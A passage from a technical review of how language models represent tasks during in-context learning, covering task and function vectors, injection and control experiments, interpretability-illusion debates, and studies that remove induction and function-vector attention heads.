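$$R_{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\text{queries right with the vector and with demonstrations}}{\text{queries right with demonstrations}}$$

Hendel and colleagues instead compare two accuracies on the same set of queries:

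$$R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations. With the vector, it answers 46 of those 80 correctly, plus 4 of the other 20. Its accuracy with the vector is 50%. The filtered measure, which counts only the 80 queries it answered correctly with demonstrations, is 46/80 = 57.5%. The ratio of its accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with demonstrations is 50/80 = 62.5%.

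The filter is reasonable for testing whether the vector can replace the demonstrations. If GPT-J doesn't know the capital of Mongolia, no description of the task will help. But a filtered score can be high on a task that the model mostly fails even with demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how useful the vector is. When Todd and colleagues removed the filter for GPT-J, accuracy dropped only slightly, and on only a few tasks.

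Neither measure subtracts what the model achieves without help. A third measure does:

$$R_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{baseline}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{baseline}}$$

Because of the filter, accuracy with demonstrations is 100% in Todd and colleagues' results. For GPT-J, adding the function vector closes 55% of the gap between the starting accuracy and 100% on zero-shot prompts, and 85% on shuffled-label prompts. The final score on shuffled-label prompts is therefore higher partly because accuracy starts higher, and partly because the vector closes more of the gap when the prompt already shows the layout and the kind of output.

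Todd and colleagues check only the first token of each answer, so "Pret" counts as "Pretoria". This makes the scoring lenient, but the accuracies also miss some of the vector's effect, because only the top prediction counts and each query has only one accepted answer. With the French vector, GPT-J gave a wrong answer for "wolf", although the probability of "lou", the start of the correct "loup", had risen by a factor of about 500 (6.3 in log probability). For "advertisement", the dataset's only accepted answer is "publicité", although "annonce" is also correct and the vector strongly promoted its first letters.

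### Hidden-state task vectors on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights (three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J) on 18 tasks with single-token answers. The tasks include finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating from Spanish, forming plurals and naming the language a person speaks. They compared ordinary prompts that included demonstrations, the query alone, and the query alone with a task vector injected.

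With the injected vector, every model kept about 80 to 90% of its few-shot accuracy, while models given only the query, without demonstrations or the vector, reached only 10 to 20%. For example, a model that scores 80% with demonstrations would score 64 to 72% with the vector.

Hidden-state task vectors aren't necessarily better than function vectors, even though these figures look better than the 57.5% for function vectors in GPT-J. The tasks and measures were different, and Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer on a development set, whereas Todd and colleagues used one layer for all tasks. When Yang and colleagues later ran both methods on the same seven datasets, the average accuracies were almost equal.

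### What a successful injection proves

A successful injection shows that adding the vector is enough to make the model perform the task in the tested setting, but the result still depends on what the model has already learned. In an antonym task, the model's weights encode which words are opposites, and its later layers have to produce "small" from "big".

Even if injecting the vector reproduces few-shot performance, that doesn't show that the model normally uses the vector. To test that, researchers have to intervene while the demonstrations are present. Hendel's test, which gives the model a query without demonstrations, can therefore show that in-context learning works when split into two stages, but not that the model makes this split itself.

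The result also applies only to the prompts, layers and models tested. Even in those tests, GPT-J with a function vector added still fails on more than 40% of the zero-shot queries that it can answer when given demonstrations. Either the vector lacks something these queries need, or adding it to one token at one layer isn't enough for the model to use what it contains.

### Control vectors

Comparing results with the bare query can show only that injecting the vector works better than injecting nothing. Researchers also need to compare it with injecting other vectors to find out whether the gain comes from the task information in the vector.

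The simplest control is a random vector of equal length. If $g$ is a vector of random numbers, then

$$r = \|v\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

has the same length as the task vector $v$ but a random direction. If $r$ raised accuracy as much as $v$, the gain would come from disturbing the model and not from anything in $v$. This control matters less for tasks with many possible answers, such as antonyms, than for tasks with only two, such as "positive" and "negative".

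A random vector is a weak control, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its component along any particular direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so adding it barely changes the activations along the directions that the later layers respond to. Almost any vector taken from a real run would have a larger effect.

Injecting another task's vector is a harder test. A translation vector and an antonym vector both come from prompts with demonstrations, so both may lead the model to give a one-word answer without repeating the query, but only the antonym vector should lead it to answer with an opposite. This control is particularly clean for function vectors because every task's vector is built from the same attention heads.

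Todd and colleagues give examples comparing the vectors for two closely related tasks, naming the next item in a series and naming the previous one. Given only "Sunday", GPT-J repeats "Sunday". With the next-item vector it answers "Monday", and with the previous-item vector "Saturday". For "z", the two vectors produce "a" and "y". Both tasks have the same kind of output, so the difference must come from the relation between input and output. In a related test, Hendel and colleagues used demonstrations of the past tense but injected a vector for the "-ing" form, and the model gave the "-ing" form for 95% of queries.

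Researchers could extract a control vector in the same way from prompts with the same words and layout but shuffled outputs. Comparing the two vectors would separate the effect of the relation between inputs and outputs from the effect of everything else in the prompt. If the control worked nearly as well as the real vector, the real vector would need to contain little more than the kind of output to explain its performance. The control is imperfect because GPT-J answers many queries correctly on shuffled prompts, so a vector from them might contain part of the real task. Todd and colleagues report neither this control nor a random vector of equal length, though they use shuffled prompts to select the heads, which partly serves the same purpose.

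They did run a control for the possibility that a function vector merely makes certain words more likely. They used gradient descent to build a new vector that, under the logit lens, gives the function vector's top 100 words nearly the same probabilities. Replacing the function vector with this new one cut accuracy from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities, so promoting the right kind of word may explain much of the effect for capitals.

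### Choosing the layer and strength on separate data

Trying many settings and reporting the best one inflates the result. Suppose a vector is useless and the model is right 10% of the time regardless. A researcher tests it at 28 layers and eight strengths, which makes 224 settings, with 50 queries each. If the errors were independent across settings, the best setting would probably score 22% or more by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller. Choosing the setting on some queries and reporting accuracy on others avoids this inflation.

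Hendel and colleagues chose the layer this way. Todd and colleagues always used the layer a third of the way through the model, which they say "works well in practice". They presumably chose this rule by comparing results for different layers, but using one rule for all tasks leaves little room for luck to raise the scores. Nadaf's later scores are the best over all layers and strengths, so luck could have raised them more.

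Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, combined separate data with two of the control vectors. This experiment uses instructions instead of demonstrations and computes a new vector for each input, so it doesn't test few-shot task vectors, but it shows how much the choice of control matters.

Shan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the number 3 with an instruction to name the next number, and then with an instruction to name the previous one. Subtracting the first hidden state from the second gives a vector for switching from "next" to "previous". Shan then added this vector while the model was working out the letter after "i". If the vector carries the operation, the answer should move from "j" towards "h". With $M$ as the log probability of "h" minus that of "j", recovery is

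$$R = \frac{M_{\text{injected}} - M_{\text{next}}}{M_{\text{previous}} - M_{\text{next}}}$$

A value of 0 means the injection changed nothing, and 1 means it worked as well as changing the instruction. The average over all 16 inputs and both directions between numbers and letters was 0.55. Random vectors of equal length gave about 0.03, and vectors for switching between other operations gave about 0.29.

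Measured against the wrong-operation control, about 0.27 of the 0.55, or half, is specific to the operation. With only the random control, nearly all of it would have seemed specific. Some of the nonspecific half may arise because different switches have something in common. For example, a switch from "next" to "mirror image" also moves the model away from "next".

Shan fixed the controls, the criteria and a list of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations before seeing the confirmation data. Five combinations passed on the first set of prompts and three on the second, but only one passed on both. The evidence for that one is strong (p = 0.007 after correction for all 36), but it is only one combination in one model.

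### Abnormal activations and inactive pathways

Even a well-controlled injection might produce the right answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The later layers learned to process the hidden states that ordinary text produces, and an injected state may be unlike any of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that interventions commonly produce such unnatural states. One method it measured shifts activations by the difference between two averages, much as mean-difference task vectors do. The shifted states differed measurably from natural ones, although the model's behaviour changed as intended.

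Such a departure can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so $v$ has no effect. A vector is worrying if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive and that happens to give the expected answer. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. The pathway doesn't matter if the claim is only that a vector can make GPT-J produce antonyms, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that GPT-J produces antonyms this way when it reads demonstrations.

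Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ transmits the number to the output. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in $h_3$ from a run on 5, the output becomes 5. We also get 5 if we leave $h_3$ alone and patch only the part of $h$ that lies along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$. This changes $h$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The second patch works because the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs makes $h_2$ nonzero, which never happens when the network runs unpatched.

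Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people and then name one again as the giver of something, so the other person's name should come next. They used gradient descent to look for a direction inside one feed-forward block that would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that can't reach the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the block's entire activation slightly increased the preference for the right name, so the block as a whole doesn't seem to carry this information.

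Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same test to $h_3$, the value the toy network really uses. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a part that can't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and without that part the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. So the test would also reject a direction the network really uses. Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2 made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

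Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. Several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. They also concede that rotating the hidden layer of the toy network would swap the genuine and spurious directions. Their argument depends on real models having distinct parts, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that a rotation shouldn't mix together. The reply seems right that their test is too strict, but it doesn't establish that changing the output reveals the route the model usually takes.

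This objection applies less strongly to the 2023 task vectors than to the direction in GPT-2. The task vectors act on the hidden state, where Makelov and colleagues consider such effects less likely because everything earlier layers have computed for that token passes through it. A direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the hidden state reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal. The task vectors also come from activations on real prompts rather than from a search for whatever changes the answer. It is easier to imagine an inactive pathway that flips a choice between two names than one that finds the opposites of hundreds of words. A task vector more plausibly activates the mechanism the model ordinarily uses to produce antonyms, though perhaps in an unusual way.

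Both methods still insert activations where the model wouldn't normally have them. In the dummy-query method, the arrow after "Corn" receives a hidden state that the model computed after "Plum". A function vector adds the outputs of late heads at an early layer. Todd and colleagues tested whether this layer mismatch matters by adding each head's average output at its own layer in GPT-J. On zero-shot prompts, the results matched the ordinary function vector for most of the six tasks, but were worse for translation into French and better for forming past tenses. The function vector's effect therefore doesn't depend on adding the late heads' outputs at an early layer.

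*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often real injections use abnormal routes. Liu and Chen built extra pathways into four models of up to 7 billion weights. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts but can become active after an injection. If switching them off reverses the answer, the injection had succeeded by an abnormal route. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

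Checking whether an injected state looks normal was a poor safeguard. On the pronoun task, successful injections that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural hidden states than other successful injections were. Searches by gradient descent were especially prone to using planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran such a search on models with the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Learned task vectors also come from gradient descent on the right answers, which is a reason to treat them with more caution than extracted ones.

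In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen limited every later feed-forward neuron to its range in ordinary runs and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful injections depended on activity outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one verb test, where the search had to avoid the directions that the model most likely uses. These figures may be too low because the check can miss unusual combinations of activity when each neuron stays within its normal range. None of the injected vectors was a few-shot task vector.

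## Does the model rely on such a vector when it reads examples?

The injection experiments don't show whether the model uses such a vector when the prompt contains examples. If it does, overwriting the vector, or removing the attention heads that produce it, should change or ruin the model's answers.

### One task in the prompt, another in the vector

Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task, A, and replaced the hidden state at the last arrow with a vector extracted from demonstrations of another task, B. Both tasks accept the same queries but require different outputs, so the answer indicates which task the model performed.

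| Demonstrations in the prompt (A) | Injected vector (B) | Accuracy on A without injection | Accuracy on B with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capitalize the letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The layers after the injection could still attend to the demonstrations of task A. If those layers normally inferred the task from the demonstrations, the model should have kept performing A, but it mostly performed B. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations.

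The vector dominates, but the test can't show that the model uses nothing else. Replacing the arrow's hidden state also erases whatever information about A had accumulated there. This favors B, because the later layers receive a finished vector for B but can get A only from what they can still read of the demonstrations. In an ordinary run, the vector and the demonstrations specify the same task, and the later layers could be using both.

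The injection also failed on more than a fifth of the queries for the first two pairs. The scores count only correct answers for B, so these failures could be answers for A or mistakes. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the remaining demonstrations may have interfered, but injected vectors are somewhat less accurate than demonstrations even without a conflict.

### Removing attention heads

A removal test disables part of the model and leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran this test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those heads' average outputs over the task data. This discards information about the particular prompt but keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them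 to zero would.

They wanted to compare two explanations of in-context learning. One is that it depends on function vector heads. The other, which Olsson and co-workers proposed in 2022, is that it depends on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. In "hot → cold, up → down, big →", an induction head at the last arrow would attend to "cold" and "down", because they followed the earlier arrows. Copying either word would give the wrong answer, but it could help indicate what kind of word should follow.

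Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by giving each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They scored function vector heads with Todd and colleagues' causal test on 26 tasks. They measured how removing heads affected performance on 19 other tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

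The function vector heads and the induction heads are mostly separate. When each set was the top 2% of heads on its score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both sets, and the other five had an overlap of 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score.

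Yin and Steinhardt then removed 1% to 20% of all heads, or about 10 to 205 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than removing random heads. The random heads serve as a control because disabling enough of any network will eventually hurt its performance.

Because the scores are correlated, some of the damage from removing induction heads might have come from heads that also act as function vector heads. A second test therefore left the top 2% of function vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, with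 70 million weights, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

This is the best evidence that ordinary in-context learning uses the heads from which function vectors come. The comparison somewhat favours those heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on correct answers in few-shot prompts but selected induction heads only for where they attend. Using separate tasks for evaluation reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. Still, the result could have been different, because a head that can restore an answer on a shuffled-label prompt might be redundant on an intact one, and removing it would then have little effect.

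The test also removes heads rather than a vector, so it shows only that the model depends on something these heads supply. That could include information about the query or individual demonstrations as well as the task.

### Why earlier work favoured induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had concluded nearly the opposite in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed a small number of induction heads from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly chance, and few-shot performance on language tasks fell close to the zero-shot level.

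Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results largely to the overlap between the two kinds of head, because induction heads also looked important in their own first test, which lacked the exclusion rule. This explanation is plausible for the language tasks, but they didn't run their test on either of Crosbie and Shutova's models. The abstract patterns may well depend on induction heads themselves, because these heads find and continue repeated patterns.

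They consider a difference in measurement even more important. Olsson and co-workers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This token-loss difference includes any benefit from a longer context, such as knowing which names have already appeared. Yin and Steinhardt measured it on 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. The result for few-shot accuracy was the reverse. So both groups could be right about the ability they measured.

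Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three newer models, each based on a 36-layer design with 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer, one began with four layers and grew during training by copying blocks of layers, and one ran a single block of eight layers twice on every pass. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more.

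But removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. All three had trained on the same text in the same order, so a model's architecture and the way it was built evidently affect how much it relies on each kind of head.

How much a model relies on such a vector also depends on the type of task. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) replaced the outputs of function vector heads only at the last token, where a function vector would act. They tested six models with about a billion weights each, including transformers, state-space models (which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention) and hybrids of the two. The heads were important for tasks that require recalling stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, but less so for tasks that require understanding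 a passage, such as detecting hate speech. The highest-scoring heads for the two types of task also differed in most of the models. Adding the heads' average outputs had little effect in one state-space model, Mamba2, and Wang and colleagues speculate that it learns from context in some other way.

### What a removal test can miss

Removing a component may change little even if the model relies on it, because other components may do the same job or take over when it is gone. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a model's five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of its gain from repeated text. In Pythia 2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. A test limited to a few heads can therefore badly understate how much a model relies on a mechanism.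 Yin and Steinhardt's test is less exposed to this problem because they removed up to a fifth of all heads.

Another difficulty is that heads can have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on a task in which each demonstration gives two numbers and a label, A or B. A hidden rule determines the label (for example, A if the numbers add up to more than 7), and the model must label a new pair. Wang selected heads whose output depended on the demonstrations' labels and divided them into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it.

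Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In one case, removing the writers reduced the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have suggested that these heads were irrelevant.

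A head's role can also change from task to task. One group of cancellers supported the correct answer when Wang tested it on antonyms. An average over many tasks, like Yin and Steinhardt's, could therefore combine helpful and harmful effects of the same head.

The method of removal can even reverse a result. For the 1-billion-weight model on one family of rules, setting the writers' outputs to zero cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing them with averages raised it to 63.4%. I would not read much into these accuracies, since the models were not much better than chance before the removal. If the number pairs were uniformly distributed, always choosing the more common label would score about 70% on that family, so some of the changes may reflect a shift towards one label rather than better application of the rule. Wang's method of selecting heads also differs from Todd and colleagues',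 so the two might pick different heads. Yin and Steinhardt report that their main result holds for several methods of removal.

### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen until training ended. Kapl and colleagues also found that function vector heads emerged later than induction heads.

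Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that the model learns early and then partly replaces with a more effective one. They also consider that function vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, which would lower their induction scores even though they still perform induction. But removing function vector heads with low induction scores still substantially reduced performance, which is evidence against this.

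The stepping-stone account remains a conjecture. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and the study did not test whether function vector heads would still develop if induction heads were suppressed during training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, some 15,000 steps before function vector heads did, which suggests that models can do some in-context learning without strong function vector heads.

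### How demonstrations combine into one vector

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model forms a task vector from its demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* proposes an explanation of how function vectors form, based mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with further tests on other Gemma and Llama models.

The experiment begins with the function vector $v$ of a single prompt with $n$ demonstrations. It then restricts attention so that the last token can read only the query and the $i$-th demonstration, which gives a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. Finally, a regression finds the weights $w_i$ that best satisfy

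$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each demonstration's weight depends on its position in the prompt, and the weights are the same for a whole batch of prompts. The mean cosine similarity between the weighted sums and the actual vectors was at least 0.925 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction), and the weighted sums accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting a weighted sum into zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

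Some of this additivity follows from the design of attention, since a head's output is a weighted sum of what it extracts from earlier tokens. The design does not prevent the weights from varying greatly between prompts, or the information extracted from one demonstration from depending heavily on the others, but both effects were small enough for the approximation to hold.

The demonstrations still influence each other. To measure this, the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations but let the last token read all of them. About two thirds of the demonstrations in each prompt were ambiguous. For example, "put → put" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, whereas "walk → walked" fits only forming the past tense.

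The past-tense prompts had ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous. Those three received 32% of the heads' attention to demonstrations when tokens in one demonstration couldn't attend to the others, about what an even split would give, and 61% when they could. On some other tasks, the heads favoured unambiguous demonstrations even without attention between demonstrations. When no demonstration was ambiguous, the heads mostly favoured the latest ones, and allowing attention between demonstrations made the heads' attention more even.

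### Where a head looks and what it copies

Interaction between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing how much attention the heads give each demonstration, for example by directing more to "walk → walked", or by changing what they copy from each one. A head computes its attention weights and the information it copies separately. It sets the weights by comparing a vector from the last token with a vector from each earlier token.

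The researchers could therefore take each part from a different run. Let $F(a, c)$ be the accuracy that results from injecting the finished vector. Here $a = 1$ if the attention weights come from a run in which the demonstrations can read each other and $a = 0$ if they can't, and $c$ does the same for the copied content. The contribution of attention is its average effect with the two kinds of content:

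$$\phi_{\text{look}} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

Swapping $a$ and $c$ gives the contribution of content. In a made-up example, accuracy is 40% with neither change, 60% with new attention only, 45% with new content only, and 70% with both. Attention then contributes (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points and content contributes (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points, which add up to the total gain of 30 points.

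In the experiments, changes in attention usually had a larger and more consistently positive effect than changes in content, which sometimes improved the vector and sometimes made it worse. So letting demonstrations interact seems to help mainly because the heads can pick out the informative ones.

Another test replaced either the demonstrations or the query when computing the last token's side of the comparison. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations changed which ones the heads attended to most. The exception was capitalization, where the query mattered more. The usual pattern fits Hendel and colleagues' idea that the model can identify the task largely independently of the query. It fits less well with theories that the model finds the demonstrations most similar to the query and reuses their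 answers.

These findings describe how function vector heads build their output during ordinary in-context learning. They don't rule out other ways the model could use the demonstrations to reach its answer, and the tasks were simple mappings between words or characters.

### The vector as a blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an injected hidden-state task vector acts as a single demonstration that combines the original ones. They call this the linear combination conjecture.

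They derive the idea from linear transformers, simplified models whose attention weights don't pass through the usual normalizing function. Each prompt contains inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i = W x_i$, with a blank token between them to represent the arrow. The matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it. Dong and colleagues prove that training can settle on a solution in which an arrow's hidden state is, apart from scaling,

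$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix}$$

where the $\beta_i$ are learned weights. The weights of models they trained had the predicted structure.

For a linear task, such a blend is a correct demonstration, because $\sum \beta_i y_i = W \sum \beta_i x_i$. The model can therefore use $z$ as it would any other example. In the linear models, injecting the vector gave results similar to one ordinary demonstration. A single example contains only partial information about $W$, which implies a limit on the tasks one vector can induce.

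The meaning of blending is less clear for words, since nothing halfway between "hot → cold" and "up → down" is an antonym pair. Dong and colleagues looked for the same steps in a large language model by multiplying each attention weight by its influence on the loss. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input–output pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on the output tokens of all the demonstrations. Injecting the vector worked best at layer 13. The conjecture predicts this order, but the order would also fit other accounts in which the last token collects information from the demonstrations.

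They also changed one demonstration at a time and measured how far the vector moved. Later demonstrations had more influence, which fits their theory and the preference for recent demonstrations reported in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. But the linear model's weights depend only on position, so it can't explain the shift of attention towards unambiguous demonstrations.

Their accuracy results for LLaMA 13B allow a rough check of whether the vector is worth one demonstration. The vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations:

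| Type of task | Vector, no demonstrations | One demonstration | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8% | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Letters and lists | 86.2% | 73.7% | 85.1% |
| Translation | 73.5% | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| Word forms and other linguistic tasks | 85.2% | 56.2% | 76.8% |

On knowledge tasks, the vector does about as well as one demonstration. On linguistic tasks, it does better than two and about as well as three (84.0%). This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten demonstrations could be more informative than any one of them. But the phrase "acts as a single demonstration" describes the form the vector is supposed to take, not its accuracy.

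The linear models trained with arrow tokens did no better than those trained without them. So, at least in this simple setting, a task vector can form, and work when injected, without the model depending on it. Dong and colleagues show that the vectors become useful if training randomly deletes tokens' hidden states, because the vectors then serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. They suggest that other disturbances play a similar role in real language models, but they don't test this.

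### Small models trained from scratch

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates when such vectors appear. This is a different group from the one that trained task vectors directly. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on families of mathematical functions, such as $y = w \cdot x$ with a new $w$ in each prompt. They then extracted hidden states and injected them into the model as it processed prompts without demonstrations.

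In a three-layer model, injection gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing, but was less accurate than in-context learning with demonstrations. The result depended on the prompt format. Vectors appeared when inputs and outputs alternated directly and a placeholder token stood at the start of the prompt, but not when a separate token stood between each input and output, as the arrow does in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained language model can use the arrow's meaning to gather information about the task, but that the arrow has no meaning to a model trained only on numbers. Dong and colleagues found usable vectors at arrow tokens in models trained from scratch, but their models had linear attention and explicit information about each token's position.

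In linear regression, the vectors were clearest in models of moderate depth and less distinct in deeper ones, apparently because the information about the task was spread over several layers. With some settings, the vector was clearest after about four demonstrations and dispersed as more were added, even though the model's predictions did not get worse.

In eight-layer models, injecting the vector did little better than guessing, although in-context learning still worked. This result is the clearest counterexample to the idea that in-context learning requires a single vector that can be moved from one prompt to another. However, the models were small and each learned one narrow family of functions, so the result doesn't show that large language models work the same way.

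Yang, Lin and colleagues restored the vectors by changing the training objective. During training, they took the hidden state at a chosen layer, injected it into a prompt without demonstrations, and added the resulting error to the usual loss. Injection then worked almost as well as demonstrations when the chosen layer was in the middle or later part of the model. In-context learning remained about as accurate as before, and on one task the models performed better when the rule changed partway through the prompt.

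## What information does the vector hold?

The vector might hold one of three main kinds of information. In the capital-city task, it might make certain words, such as "Paris" and "London", more likely. It might specify the set of allowed outputs, here capital cities, while information from the query determines which one the model produces. Or it might act as an instruction that specifies the relation between input and output, so that later layers look up the capital of whichever country is in the query.

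The vector can't contain the answer itself, because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. There is fairly good evidence that many task vectors contain information about the outputs, and that for most tasks this information alone isn't enough to make them work. The form of the remaining information is much less clear.

### Decoding vectors into words

The most direct approach is to apply the logit lens to the vector itself. Todd and colleagues did this for their function vectors in GPT-J and list the five highest-ranked tokens for each task:

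| Task | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | word fragments and garbled characters |

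For the first four tasks, the decoded tokens are possible outputs or at least have the right form. The antonym vector decodes to words about opposition and reversal. A list of possible outputs wouldn't help much with antonyms, since almost any adjective is the opposite of another. The French vector decodes to nonsense, although it raises GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts to 44.7%.

A vector that decodes to nonsense may still hold information about the outputs, because a vector meant for the middle layers need not be in a form that the model's output matrix can decode. Yang and colleagues trained vectors for classifying film reviews at layers 8 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The layer 8 vector decoded to unrelated tokens and the layer 24 vector to words related to the task, although early injection generally works better than late injection. Later layers apparently convert the early vector into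 a more word-like form. But in two larger models, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, even the late vectors decoded to many irrelevant Chinese tokens.

Nadaf decoded mean-difference vectors from six newer models and found almost no meaningful words. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct output for its task, depending on the model. This count is strict, because a past-tense verb that isn't in the dataset counts as a miss. But the past-tense vector in Llama 3.1 8B decoded to tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", which aren't English verbs. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception. In the same model, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the letters required.

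Nadaf describes these results as replicating those of Todd and colleagues, but the two studies disagree on past tenses and plurals. This may be because a mean difference contains every change that demonstrations make to a hidden state, not only the outputs of selected heads. The studies also used different models.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

The control in which Todd and colleagues rebuilt a function vector from its decoded words tests the first possibility directly. Let $D(v)$ be the probabilities that the lens produces for a vector $v$, and let $Q_k$ be the probabilities for the original function vector, restricted to its top $k$ words and rescaled to add up to one. Gradient descent then looks for

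$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k,\, D(v)\big)$$

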